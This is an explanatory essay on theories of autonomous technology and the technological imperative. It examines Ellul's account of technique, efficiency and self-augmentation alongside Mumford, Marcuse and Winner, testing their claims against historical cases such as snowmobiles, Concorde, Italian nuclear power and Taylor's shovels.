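# Autonomous technology and the technological imperative: Ellul, Mumford, Winner and the claim that societies cannot refuse a technology

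## The critics, their books and what they meant by technology

Autonomous technology is the idea that technical change follows its own course, outside effective human direction. In the twentieth century several historians, sociologists and philosophers made the stronger claim that modern societies can no longer refuse a technology. They argued that once an effective method exists, people adopt it, rearrange their lives around it and leave those who hold out at a heavy disadvantage. They thought people could lose the power to choose even while making every decision along the way, and few of them believed that machines have wills.

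No law obliges anyone to own a car, for example, but where nearly everybody drives, shops and employers move to places that drivers can reach, buses lose their passengers, and a household without a car struggles to get to work or buy food. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, described this as a change in what people need. People have always needed to move about, but at a certain stage of technical development this becomes a need for cars, airlines or something equally effective, as basic as the need for oxen or a good pair of sandals may once have been. A family that buys a car under these conditions does choose it, in the sense that it compares models and signs for the loan, but it had no say over how far away the shops and jobs are.

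### The writers and the world they wrote in

Lewis Mumford (1895–1990), an American critic of cities and architecture, came to the subject first. He had no college degree and, according to Halton in *A Brief Biography of Lewis Mumford*, preferred to call himself simply a writer. Lybeck writes in *The critical theory of Lewis Mumford* that he often gets credit for founding the history of technology as a discipline with *Technics and Civilization* (1934). His later, darker argument appeared in a short essay, *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), and at length in the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine*, *Technics and Human Development* (1967) and *The Pentagon of Power* (1970).

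Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) taught the history and sociology of institutions at the University of Bordeaux and wrote theology as a Protestant layman. He published *La Technique* in 1954, and judging by The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, almost nobody in France noticed. The English translation, *The Technological Society* (1964), found its readers in the United States. He returned to the subject in a 1977 book, published in English in 1980 as *The Technological System*.

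Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979) belonged to the Frankfurt School, a circle of Marxist social theorists whom the Nazis drove out of Germany. He wrote *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology* (1941) in American exile and later published *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Marcuse*, people called him the guru of the New Left, a title he rejected. Helmut Schelsky, a conservative West German sociologist, argued in 1961 that the modern state increasingly just carries out what technical facts require. Jürgen Habermas, a younger heir of the Frankfurt School, took up Marcuse's argument and attacked the technocratic outlook in "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), an essay he wrote for Marcuse's seventieth birthday.

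Langdon Winner, an American political scientist, read most of these critics as a student at Berkeley. In December 1964 he heard a speaker on the steps of the university's Sproul Hall tell the crowd to put their bodies upon the gears of the machine. In *Autonomous Technology* he examined the whole tradition to see which of its claims held up. He is the most careful of the critics and the most willing to concede that the idea of autonomous technology looks bizarre on the surface.

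The organization theorists offer a different kind of evidence from the critics, who seldom counted anything. Ellul deliberately kept statistics out of his argument and relied on what he took to be a logic internal to the facts. Joan Woodward, a British industrial sociologist, compared manufacturing firms in Essex in the 1950s to find out whether a firm's production methods determined how it managed its people. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, was still working on a version of that question in the 1980s.

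Total war shaped nearly all of this writing. Governments had planned whole economies around armaments, and the planning continued after 1945. The Vichy regime dismissed Ellul from his post in 1940, and he spent the rest of the occupation farming and helping Jewish families and resistance fighters to escape. Mumford lost his son Geddes in the war in 1944 and was publicly criticising nuclear weapons by 1946. When Ellul published *La Technique*, the United States and the Soviet Union were already in an arms race, and computers were moving from science fiction into the newspapers. Ten years later, Mumford called the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers "the pyramid builders of our own age".

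In the same setting, the idea could also serve as an excuse. In his memoirs, Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes. Winner rejects the excuse, but he finds it telling that European and American readers accepted it so willingly. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending whom Winner also discusses, wrote that men may be captives, but only of other men. He objected that talk of a weapons system with a grip of its own draws attention away from the officials who run it.

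War is also when refusing an effective technology is most dangerous, so the critics may have mistaken something true of wartime for a general truth. That objection is fair for the bomb but fits their other cases less well. Ellul wrote about progressive schooling, professional sport and vocational guidance, and Mumford about consumer comforts, and military threats don't force anyone to adopt these. If the critics are right about these cases, something other than military rivalry must explain them.

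### Technique, technics and technology

The critics used three similar words for different things. Ellul used *technique* to mean all rationally devised methods, in every field of activity, that aim at the greatest efficiency. Machines are only one part of it, and a standardized school test is technique just as much as a lathe is. *The Technological System* (Elwell, 2026), a chapter of *Technique and Control*, reads the concept in the same broad way, to include devices, organizational practices and the habits of mind behind both.

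The English title of Ellul's main book, *The Technological Society*, hides this because it leads readers to expect a book about machines. The French title means "technique, or the stake of the century". The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* distinguishes technique from technology in both French and English. Winner disagreed. He pointed out that Webster's dictionary defined technology in 1909 as industrial science, the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts, and in 1961 as the totality of means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture. By the 1970s, he thought, even the later definition was too narrow for everyday usage, in which "technology" had become about as broad as Ellul's *technique*. Winner may well have been right about usage, but the French sense deserves its own word because anyone who takes "technology" to mean devices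 will misread Ellul on almost every page.

Mumford's word is *technics*, by which he means tools and machines together with the forms of work and organization that go with them. In his history, the first great machines consisted of people. He wrote in the 1964 essay that the early kings of the Near East assembled work armies, military armies and bureaucracies out of standardized, replaceable human parts, before anyone had harnessed a horse or made a wheel. Technics also includes the potter's workshop and the farmyard, where skill and custom governed the work and nobody tried to maximize output. So Mumford could speak of a good technics that had existed and that people might rebuild. Ellul could not describe such work as good technique, because his definition excludes a craft that accepts a lower yield for the sake of beauty or custom.

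Marcuse contrasted "technology" with "technics". 馬渡 (2015), in *ヘルベルト・マルクーゼにおける技術論の構想*, a Japanese article on how his thinking about technology took shape, explains that "technology" for Marcuse meant the technical whole of social production, bound up with capitalism and political rule. "Technics" was narrower, and Marcuse hoped that people could use it for their own liberation by joining it to labour, as he thought during the war, or to art, as he thought in the 1960s. According to an editor's note to his 1941 essay, Marcuse still regarded technique as politically neutral at that date, but later did not. Schelsky and Habermas wrote in German, where *Technik* can mean either technique or technology, depending on the context.

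Winner proposed four terms for use in his own book: *apparatus* for physical devices, *technique* for skills and routines, *organization* for technical arrangements of people, and *network* for large systems that link people and apparatus over distance. His "technique" is therefore much narrower than Ellul's, so the word's meaning changes when he quotes Ellul.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

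A person who says that technology is out of control may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

*Technological determinism* is the claim that technology is the main cause of the form a society takes. Winner divides the strict version into two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all patterns of social life, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of change. He names the anthropologist Leslie White as one of the few who accepted both. White described a culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social arrangements above it and philosophy on top, each shaped by what lay beneath. The standard objection is that nobody can isolate one cause among climate, religion, markets, law and other factors, and that societies also shape their technology, as when Japanese and Italian tools each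 reflect the country they come from.

The *autonomy* claim is that each device or method grows out of earlier ones by a logic that no one directs. The *technological imperative*, a phrase with several senses, is the claim that people must adopt a technology, or must serve it once they have.

Technological determinism does not require that technology be autonomous or that societies be unable to refuse it. Winner mentions Rousseau, who advised care with every innovation because innovations alter institutions and public morals in subtle ways. Applied to machines, this advice assumes both that technology has deep effects on society and that a prudent people can turn a machine down, since caution would be pointless if the machine's adoption were inevitable.

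Technology could also develop autonomously without shaping society. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails, two of the basic elements of the railway, and Greek society went on as before. The engine remained a toy, and the cart was used only to wheel gods onto the stage. An observer could have believed both that each such invention necessarily led to the next and that none of them changed how people lived.

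The technological imperative can hold even where the other claims do not. For example, a hospital might decide, after a free debate, to begin transplanting hearts. It could have declined, and the surrounding society may hardly change. But from then on it must find donor hearts, which Winner observes had not been scarce before, since each person had one.

Real cases mix these claims, and separating them shows which ones the evidence bears on. Winner retells a study by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto of the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in northern Finland who took up the snowmobile in the 1960s after a schoolteacher brought one for fishing trips. Snowmobiles let them do the yearly roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the reindeer tame. The reindeer went wild, and after that only an organized drive of snowmobiles could gather them. Many families could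 not afford to buy and run a machine, so they sold their stock and gave up herding, and a highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal.

This is good evidence for an imperative, because the old method stopped working once most herders had abandoned it. It is some evidence for determinism, though Pelto thought that differences between individual herders also mattered and declined to call the technology the sole cause. It is no evidence for autonomy, because the Skolts neither designed the snowmobile nor watched it evolve. They bought it from a manufacturer for a reason they could state.

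Critics and defenders often overlook the difference between the claim that technology develops autonomously and the claim that it determines social life. In his later essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner gave the name "naive technological determinism" to a view that combines the two, in which technology develops by an internal dynamic alone and then acts directly on society. Historians have found that view easy to refute. But a historian who shows that governments and firms steered an invention at every step has answered only the autonomy claim, because the people who had to live with the result may still have had no choice.

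### What each author has to answer

The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* recounts that Winner proposed asking what governs, where political scientists traditionally ask who governs. He meant whether some conditions and requirements control an advanced society no matter who holds office. That question is too broad to test, but it can be divided into four questions to ask about each author's work, and the car shows that these can have different answers.

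Explanations differ on what selects a technology. An economist might say that drivers compared the car with the tram and found it faster. A political critic would look at the interests of car makers and road builders. Winner would add that a long series of small adaptations can produce a result that nobody compared with anything. What enforces the selection afterwards also varies. Commuters keep using the car because they live far from work and have to arrive on time. A country that declines a weapon may be threatened by a neighbour's army, while a person who declines a comfort may lose only that comfort.

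Winner notes that a few people make technical decisions that bind everyone else, as when the shipowner Aristotle Onassis decided to build supertankers, and that each generation inherits a technical world it did not choose. The claim that a society cannot refuse a technology may therefore be true of most of its members but not of the few who make the decisions.

The critics differ most on whether any way out remains. Ellul came closest to a remedy in later essays, where he called for what The New Atlantis translates as an "ethics of nonpower", under which people agree not to do everything they are able to do. Mumford thought that much technology could still be repaired democratically. Because a glut of cars was destroying cities, he proposed redesigning them for people on foot.

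## Ellul on technique and why it grows by itself

Ellul saw so little chance of a way out because of how he believed technique grows. He makes this argument in the second chapter of *The Technological Society*, pages 61 to 147 of the English edition. In a note to the reader, he qualifies his broad definition of technique by explaining that the "absolute efficiency" of its methods means the greatest efficiency people can reach at a given stage of development.

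A carpenter who planes a board the way his father did carries out what Ellul calls a technical operation, and people have done that for as long as they have had tools. The technical phenomenon, in his terms, begins when somebody compares ways of planing boards to find the one best way. Ellul thinks that since the eighteenth century people in the West have extended this search to nearly everything they do. Efficiency is part of his definition of technique, so his finding that technique is always efficient proves little. His claims about its growth are more interesting, because they don't follow from the definition and history could show them wrong.

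### Older techniques and the room for choice

According to Ellul, earlier societies applied techniques in only a few areas of life, and even there the work often served some other purpose. He mentions the New England bee, where neighbours gathered to do a job that was little more than a pretext for company. Tools were few and rough, and people made up for a poor tool with skill instead of looking for a better one. Methods were also tied to one people's customs and beliefs, so they spread slowly and often made little sense to neighbouring peoples.

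His argument depends most on the remaining trait, that people had room for choice. A community could keep a clumsy method because people liked it. Technique touched so little of life that a man who disliked the technical side of his society could leave it for a contemplative life.

This overstates how freely people chose their techniques in the past. In the fourteenth century the abbot of St Albans, in England, seized his tenants' hand mills so that they would have to pay to grind at the abbey's mill, and he paved a floor with the stones. The tenants had no choice of technique because their landlord had taken it away, whereas Ellul claims that in the modern period the choice disappears without anyone having to remove it.

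### Seven characteristics of modern technique

Ellul ascribes seven characteristics to modern technique but discusses two of them only briefly, because he thinks everyone has noticed them. One is rationality. People divide labour, set standards and write production norms, which leaves out spontaneity and personal invention. The other is artificiality, by which he means that people are replacing their natural surroundings with a manufactured world and not letting nature recover. He imagines a time when artificial northern lights have ended the night.

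Ellul uses "automatism" for his claim that a calculation of efficiency determines which method people use, so nobody really chooses. He uses "self-augmentation" for his claim that technique grows out of earlier technique, and he argues for this one the most carefully of his seven characteristics of technique.

By monism he means that all techniques form one whole, with the same traits everywhere, so that nobody can keep the good uses and drop the bad ones. A person either uses a technique by its own rules or doesn't use it. In one of his examples, police who want to be sure of catching every criminal must eventually watch everybody, whatever they first intended. Monism is the easiest of the seven to find exceptions to. American shoe shops used to X-ray customers' feet to check the fit, and from the 1950s one state after another banned the machines, while hospitals went on using X-rays. Ellul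 could reply that the machines were never much use for fitting shoes, but the states banned them because of the radiation.

Universalism is both geographical and qualitative. Trade and war carry the same methods to every country, and within each country the methods spread to every kind of activity. Autonomy, the last characteristic, is the claim that nothing outside technique decides its course. Critics have attacked it more than any of the others.

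### Self-augmentation, step by step

Ellul writes that technique now progresses almost without decisive intervention by human beings. In his account people still work on it, since almost everyone in a modern society admires technique and tries to do their own job a little better. Thousands of mechanics, clerks and engineers make small, anonymous improvements, and he thinks these add up to more than the famous inventions do.

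He then argues that the methods people already have largely fix what they can find next. Once the parts of a solution exist, anyone sufficiently up to date can put them together, which is why people in different countries so often make the same discovery at the same time. Two American social scientists, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, had already listed 148 such cases in 1922. The best known is probably the telephone, for which lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office on the same day in 1876. The list is good evidence that a particular inventor is seldom indispensable, but weaker evidence that nobody directs invention, since rivals may be chasing the same customers or government money. It also leaves out inventions that only one person thought of.

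The process continues because each new technique creates a problem that people solve with another. Ellul's example is cotton. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. James Hargreaves responded with the spinning jenny, which led to more yarn than the weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright then responded with a power loom.

Ellul's domestic example is the kitchen grinder that shreds food waste and flushes it down the sink. It gets rid of the garbage but loads the rivers with organic matter, which uses up their oxygen, so engineers must find a way to put oxygen back. He concludes that technique produces problems that only technique can solve. He was wrong in this case, because a ban was also a good solution and required no new machine. New York City banned kitchen grinders in most homes for many years, largely to protect its sewers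 and waterways, and lifted the ban in 1997 after a trial suggested that the harm would be small.

Ellul concludes, bleakly, that the human being is "always necessary" but that in the end anyone with the training will do. In the future, man will apparently act only as a "recording device", noting the effects that techniques have on one another. These two statements fit together badly, because someone who is always necessary has work to do, while a recording device only registers work that is already going on.

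Ellul states two laws of self-augmentation. Technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization, and it tends to grow geometrically, multiplying by a constant factor in each period instead of adding a constant amount.

### Does technique grow geometrically?

Ellul expects geometric growth because techniques combine. The more techniques there are, the more combinations people can try, so discoveries turn up almost without anyone intending them. Ten techniques make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, by the formula n(n−1)/2, so doubling the number of techniques roughly quadruples the number of pairs. That is quadratic growth, which any increasing geometric progression eventually overtakes.

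The count does grow geometrically if people can combine any number of techniques at once. The number of combinations of two or more is 2ⁿ − n − 1, which is 1,013 for ten techniques, 2,036 for eleven and more than a million for twenty, so it roughly doubles with each new technique. Nearly all of these combinations are useless, though, such as a loom with a vaccine and a tax form.

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a better argument for Ellul's conclusion in "Recombinant Growth" (1998), which compares research to the cross-pollination of plant varieties. In his model, new ideas come from pairs of old ones and can then be paired themselves. If one untried pair in ten yields something useful, ten ideas become about 20 after two rounds, 49 after four and 130 after five. The growth rate keeps rising, which is more than Ellul claimed. But Weitzman's main point was that somebody has to develop each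 promising pair into a usable form. As the pairs multiply, the people and money to develop them become scarce, and growth then depends on how much a society spends on development. So the model supports Ellul on the supply of possibilities but contradicts his view that they develop by themselves.

Ellul also writes that the number of scientists has doubled every decade for a century and a half, and he takes this as a sign that the process generates itself. Fifteen doublings multiply a quantity by 32,768, so if a million scientists were at work in 1950, there would have been about 30 in the world in 1800. The Royal Society in London alone had several hundred fellows then, even if many were gentlemen amateurs.

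Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, collected such figures in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He did find that the number of engineers in the United States doubled every ten years. Membership of scientific institutes doubled about every fifteen years, which is roughly a thousandfold increase over 150 years, and the number of important discoveries doubled about every twenty. Price expected the growth to level off, because otherwise there would soon be more scientists than people.

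On these figures, institute members would increase sixteenfold in sixty years and important discoveries eightfold, so each discovery would take twice as many people. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures the same thing for recent decades. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each researcher achieves, and finds that the number of researchers has risen steeply while the achievement of each has fallen. The density of computer chips has grown geometrically, doubling about every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) reproduces a passage of the paper that puts the fall in chip research productivity at 7 percent a year, alongside similar results for crop yields and new drugs. For the United States as a whole,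 Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes the paper's finding that research productivity halves every 13 years. The country would have to double its research effort in that time just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark for whether ideas are getting "harder" to find. A doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand transistors to a chip and a doubling now adds billions, so counted in transistors, each researcher achieves far more than before. The objection to the word "harder" is fair, but it doesn't help Ellul, because his law predicts constant percentage growth.

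*Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay for readers outside economics, argues that growth need not stop merely because ideas get harder to find. That seems right, and Ellul could even cite the rising number of researchers as support, since he counted everyone's enthusiasm for technique as part of the process. But the growth then lasts only as long as governments and firms keep hiring researchers, and they can decide to stop. The evidence fits his remark that people are always necessary, but is hard to reconcile with his description of them as a "recording device".

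### Can a society go backwards?

Ellul claims in his law of irreversibility that technical progress never halts or retreats, except when a whole society collapses and people lose techniques. The law concerns progress as a whole, so the disappearance of canal barges or vacuum tubes doesn't contradict it, since people replaced them with something more effective.

Concorde is a harder case for Ellul. It crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, and when the airlines retired it in 2003, their passengers went back to flights of about seven hours. Ellul could answer that Concorde burned so much fuel per passenger that the slower aircraft were more efficient. That may be true, but if losing a faster machine can count as progress on another measure, it is hard to say what would count as a retreat.

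A real test would be a society that gave up a working technique for reasons other than efficiency and didn't collapse, and Italy comes close. After the Chernobyl accident, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. The government had shut the last reactors by 1990, and a second referendum in 2011 blocked a return. Italy kept buying electricity from France, much of it nuclear, so it stopped producing nuclear power but not using it. Even so, it abandoned the technique at home and did not resume it for decades.

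Techniques can also disappear because nobody maintains them. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons programme had lost the ability to make Fogbank, a classified warhead material. The programme had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and most of the people who understood it had left. Recovering the process took years. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend on so much unwritten skill that people could in a sense uninvent them if they stopped designing and testing them. Nobody wanted to give up Fogbank, so this is not a case of refusal, but it shows that technical progress lasts only while particular people practise and teach it.

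### Autonomy, and who does the acting

Ellul begins his account of autonomy with Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory work and treated the plant as a closed organism, an end in itself. Ellul extends this idea to society, arguing that technique's own internal necessities now determine it, rather than economic and political conditions. Moral judgment doesn't constrain it either, he argues, because people assess a method only by technical criteria. He makes an exception for the laws of physics and biology, which engineers have to obey in order to use them. He makes no such exception for human beings. Because people are variable and make mistakes, technicians either replace them with machines or train the variability out of them. Ellul compares a person in this position to the slug that starts a slot machine and takes no further part.

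Many readers have objected that this makes an abstraction into an agent. Ellul writes that technique tolerates, demands and eliminates, and in the passage on self-augmentation he grants it "a life independent of our power of decision". But he defines technique as a collection of methods, and methods don't want anything. If the sentences are only shorthand, a reader should be able to replace them with sentences about people. This is easy with the cotton story, since weavers short of yarn were willing to pay for it and Hargreaves saw an opportunity. It is much harder with the claim that technique accepts no moral judgment. In terms of people, that claim means that engineers, managers and officials never let a moral objection settle a technical question, and the shoe-shop X-rays show that this is false. Writing about technique instead of people lets Ellul present what usually happens as what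 always happens.

### What *The Technological System* changed

Ellul returned to the problem in 1977 with *The Technological System*, whose English translator writes "technology" for technique. He now claimed that technique had become a system, and he illustrated this with an engineer's comparison of two factories. In the old one, workshops kept stocks between them, so a breakdown in one did little harm in the next. In the new one, a single line of huge machines runs without stocks, so a stoppage anywhere can halt everything. The International Jacques Ellul Society summarizes his general idea of a system as a set of elements with privileged, almost exclusive relations to one another. Ellul also revised his list of technique's characteristics. He kept autonomy, universality and self-augmentation, changed monism to unity, and added acceleration and ambivalence, the idea that good and bad effects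 come mixed.

Ellul also answers the charge about agency. He writes that it would be an error to treat technology as a self-sufficient entity, and that nobody should "anthropologize" it. In his view, every technology develops within an economic, political and intellectual setting and comes to nothing without one. He makes fun of the popular writer David Rorvik for describing laboratory experiments as if everyone would be living with them in twenty years. He compares the new factory's control room to a brain, but adds in *The Technological System* that the structure "is not alive in any way" and needs trained, responsible people who won't strike.

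The idea of a system answers part of the objection because it gives Ellul a mechanism that needs no will. People who depend on one another's machines have to adjust whenever any of them changes something. But the book's opening sentence describes technology as "not content" with being the determining factor in our world, so Ellul still wrote as if technology had a will after disclaiming the idea. In *The Technological Bluff*, first published in French in 1988, he wrote of his first study that he had no need to correct or modify anything (Ellul, 2021, online text).

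A sociologist can call a system autonomous without thinking of it as a person. The German theorist Niklas Luhmann described the mass media this way, as a system that produces its own elements. According to *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, a paper that tries to combine the two men's ideas, Luhmann declined to regard technology as a whole as autonomous, though he noted how much society had come to depend on it.

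Ellul's best reason for doubting that there is an agent is what he calls the absence of feedback. In his account, technology cannot yet correct its errors by acting on their source, although he allowed that it might be developing this ability. But people do sometimes correct the errors. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of them. If Ellul replied that this correction came from outside the system, he would be conceding that governments acted on technique from outside, which his account of autonomy says they can no longer do.

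## Ellul on efficiency as the only ground of choice

When governments cut production of ozone-destroying gases, they had to weigh cheap and useful products against damage to the ozone layer. Ellul thinks that people in modern societies hardly ever make such comparisons, because once they have calculated which method is most efficient, they have nothing left to weigh. He argues this on pages 79 to 82 of *The Technological Society*, the first part of his account of automatism, which concerns the choice among technical methods. He treats people who keep to non-technical methods separately, and there he relies more on the power of the state.

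### The one best way

Ellul starts from "the one best way", a slogan of Taylor and other efficiency engineers of the early twentieth century. He argues that once people have measured the results of each method of doing a job and ranked the methods, they adopt the best one, and are no more free in this than in deciding whether 4 is greater than 3. A manager who orders a new machine is therefore only recording a result, which Ellul says a machine could also do.

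Ellul writes, for example, that when surgeons learn to perform an operation that used to be impossible, nobody chooses it. He expects the objection that people sometimes drop a method that works well. Industrialists who had concentrated production in giant plants later tried to disperse it, but in his view they did so because further analysis had shown that the giant plants were less efficient in some other respect.

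The argument fits some jobs well. By his own account, Taylor found at the Bethlehem steel works in Pennsylvania that a labourer moved the most material in a day when each shovelful weighed about 21 pounds. The men had been bringing their own shovels, so the firm began supplying small ones for heavy ore and large ones for light ashes. The average man went from moving 16 tons a day to 59, and the cost of handling a ton fell by more than half. A manager who wanted to move material cheaply had no reason to go back. But the firm also cut its yard force from at least 400 men to about 140, and the men who lost their jobs might have preferred the old method.

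Ellul applies the argument to methods of every kind, which Ritzer (2013) regards as Ellul's fundamental weakness. Ritzer, a sociologist known for his work on fast-food chains, asks whether his own routine for writing essays deserves the same criticism as the one McDonald's imposes on its cooks. Ellul's account fits the cook much better. The cook has to follow a method that other people have measured and chosen, whereas nobody ranks Ritzer's routine against anyone else's, so he can keep it because he likes it.

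### What the ranking leaves out

The numbers 3 and 4 lie on one scale, but most methods have several results that people care about. Efficiency is a ratio of what people get to what they give up for it, so the ranking of methods depends on what people count. Suppose a factory can use method A, which makes 100 units an hour and injures four workers a year, or method B, which makes 90 units an hour and injures one worker a year. Method A is more efficient per hour, but over a year of 2,000 hours it makes only 50,000 units per injury, compared with 180,000 for method B.

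To combine the two measures, someone has to put a price on an injury. If the firm earns $3 on each unit, method A brings in an extra $60,000 a year and causes three more injuries. A is then better if an injury is priced below $20,000, and B is better if it is priced above that. Nobody can find that price by measuring the machines. Neither method is more efficient until somebody decides what an injury is worth, and that decision is the kind of choice Ellul says has disappeared.

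A method that made 100 units an hour with one injury would be better than both A and B however people weighed output against injuries, so Ellul's comparison with 3 and 4 is sound in this case. He is right wherever one method is at least as good as its rivals in every respect that matters to the people concerned, and better in at least one.

Son (2013), in *Are we still pursuing efficiency?*, notes that Ellul repeatedly stressed efficiency but never worked out the concept. The philosopher of technology Albert Borgmann went further, calling efficiency a "systematically incomplete concept" because people must fix their goals before they can apply it (quoted in Lipps 2019, *Efficiency and Availability*). He proposed that modern technology aims at availability, which means making goods instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe and easy to get. Lipps thinks this more definite account explains much that Ellul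 only observed. But the four qualities can conflict, as when a faster car is also more dangerous, so availability doesn't settle every choice either.

Ellul's surgical example runs into the same difficulty. In 1981 the American physician Barbara McNeil and her colleagues asked 37 healthy volunteers to imagine having cancer of the larynx. Surgery to remove the larynx gave a better chance of survival but took away normal speech, while radiation usually preserved the voice. Real patients might choose differently, but about one in five of these volunteers preferred radiation even though they knew it gave a lower chance of survival.

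### The habit of counting

Ellul could grant all this and reply that people rarely make a deliberate decision about what an injury is worth. They use the measures they already have, which are mostly of things that are easy to count. The factory records its output daily and probably its injuries yearly, but it has no figure for boredom or for the pleasure of doing a job well. On this view people could in principle choose other measures, but they follow habit without noticing that they have a choice.

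This is his best reply, and schools offer some support for it. The New Atlantis applies his argument to standardized testing in American public schools, where teachers and officials work on raising scores and lose sight of what education is for. Coccimiglio (2023), in *The Limits of the Ideology of Efficiency in the Field of Education*, similarly argues that governments now use evaluation to decide which university research areas and institutions get money, and so judge knowledge by its measurable return. Neither author shows that schools and universities would have done better without the measurements, but both describe how a measure that officials adopt for convenience can come to define the aim of the work.

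People also sometimes change their habits of counting on purpose. In 1911 Wisconsin passed a law that made employers compensate injured workers without proof of fault, and by 1948 every American state had such a law. In the factory example, a law like this could raise the cost of an injury above $20,000 and make method B cheaper, although neither machine had changed. The factory's accountants would then be recording a choice that legislators had made.

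Ellul might answer that the legislators could protect the workers only by turning an injury into a sum of money, so even their correction was a calculation. That is true, and a reasonable worry, but it differs from his original complaint because he would be conceding that people outside the calculation can change its result.

### Whether the best method wins

People don't always adopt the most efficient method, even when everyone agrees on how to measure efficiency. In 1945 the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that would supply an adult with the recommended nutrients. The diet he found cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices and consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. Two years later, government mathematicians used a new method of calculation to find a diet that cost 24 cents less. Clerks did the arithmetic on desk calculators, in a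 process very close to the machine that Ellul imagined. Stigler said that nobody recommended such diets for anyone.

Stigler had left out taste and variety, and a diet that included them would have cost more. Somebody would then have had to decide how much more a pleasant dinner was worth, which the clerks couldn't calculate.

The history of the bicycle is more favourable to Ellul than his critics suppose. Son cites it, from work by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, as the standard case against him. Riders in the 1870s and 1880s disagreed about what a bicycle was for. Young sportsmen wanted speed and liked the high-wheeler, with its huge front wheel, while many women and older men wanted something they were less likely to fall off. Son reports the outcome as a victory for the group that preferred safety to speed. In Pinch and Bijker's account, however, the air-filled tyre did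 much to end the disagreement. Its makers had introduced it to reduce vibration, but riders on low bicycles then began winning races with it. Riders had a real choice while they had to choose between speed and safety, but once the low bicycle was both faster and safer, they had hardly any reason to hesitate, and the high-wheeler soon disappeared.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg reverses Ellul's claim, arguing that people call a technology efficient because it has succeeded, when its success may have owed a good deal to circumstance. Once a design wins, engineers spend years improving it and nobody improves its rivals, so it later looks as if it had been the best from the start. Ellul had noticed something similar, writing in a 1948 book that people of his time took whatever succeeded as justified. Coccimiglio finds in Ellul's work the paradox that people pursue efficiency in order to succeed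 and then call every success efficient.

Son uses this to defend Ellul, proposing that people in a technological society do things "in the name of" efficiency, whether or not they achieve any. They accept a device once somebody has called it efficient, and they can call almost anything efficient by adjusting the goal and the period of the calculation. A smartphone saves time if its owner counts only the emails answered on the train, but perhaps wastes it if he also counts the hours spent downloading applications. Son says people can justify both a nuclear power station and a regional network of solar panels in the same way.

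Son's reading makes Ellul much harder to refute with historical evidence, and it accurately describes much advertising and management talk. But accepting it means giving up the argument about 3 and 4. If people can call both the nuclear station and the solar panels efficient, efficiency does not determine which one a government builds. Officials must have chosen on some other ground and used the word afterwards to justify the choice.

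### The shelved patents

Ellul himself raises an awkward case, in which capitalist firms buy the patents on new machines but never put the machines to work. Inventors produce improvements faster than a firm can recover the money it spent on its last machines, so a firm that always installed the newest would ruin itself. He connects this with a communist criticism of the time, that capitalism holds back technical progress for profit. He concludes that automatism threatens capitalism and signals its end.

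Some of this shelving has an ordinary accounting explanation. Suppose a firm has already paid for an old machine that makes a unit for $10 in labour and fuel. A new machine would do it for $6, but its purchase price comes to $5 for each unit it will ever make. Switching would raise the firm's cost to $11 a unit, so it does better to wait until the old machine wears out. An engineer who looks only at labour and fuel would still call the new machine more efficient, because that measure leaves out the purchase price.

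Other firms have shelved inventions to protect the rest of their business. The historian Mark Clark found that engineers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had built a working answering machine by the mid-1930s. AT&T's managers kept it off the market because they feared that customers would use the telephone less if they thought someone might be recording them. AT&T could wait because it had a near-monopoly. Its managers based their choice on profit and rejected the more capable machine.

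Ellul could point out that the delay didn't last. German engineers developed magnetic tape recording in the same decade, and American firms adopted it after the war. This supports his view that a technique is hard to hold back, but not his explanation, because those firms adopted tape to make money.

Ellul's forecast about capitalism has held up poorly. Communist governments claimed to let technical progress proceed freely, but Soviet managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and many avoided new machines because stopping production to install one could cost them the bonus. Capitalism outlived the Soviet Union, and in both systems managers followed the measure that determined their pay. If Ellul replied that profit is efficiency in the use of capital and that meeting a target is another kind of efficiency, "efficiency" would cover any goal an employer rewards, and the claim that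 efficiency selects the method would no longer rule anything out.

### The charge of fatalism

Many readers have taken Ellul to mean that choosing a method is like comparing 3 with 4, and that nothing can be done about it. The New Atlantis cites a 1971 reviewer who found it absurd that Ellul kept insisting there was no hope of escape, and the historian Christopher Lasch, who wrote of Ellul's "technological determinism".

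Ellul answers the charge in his foreword to the 1964 American edition, where he calls his picture a forecast and names three events that would make it false. A general war could destroy so much that no technological society remained. A growing number of people could become fully aware of the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and decide to assert their freedom. Or God could intervene. He leaves the last two out of his analysis because they lie outside sociology, but he reminds readers that he is describing what will happen "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself".

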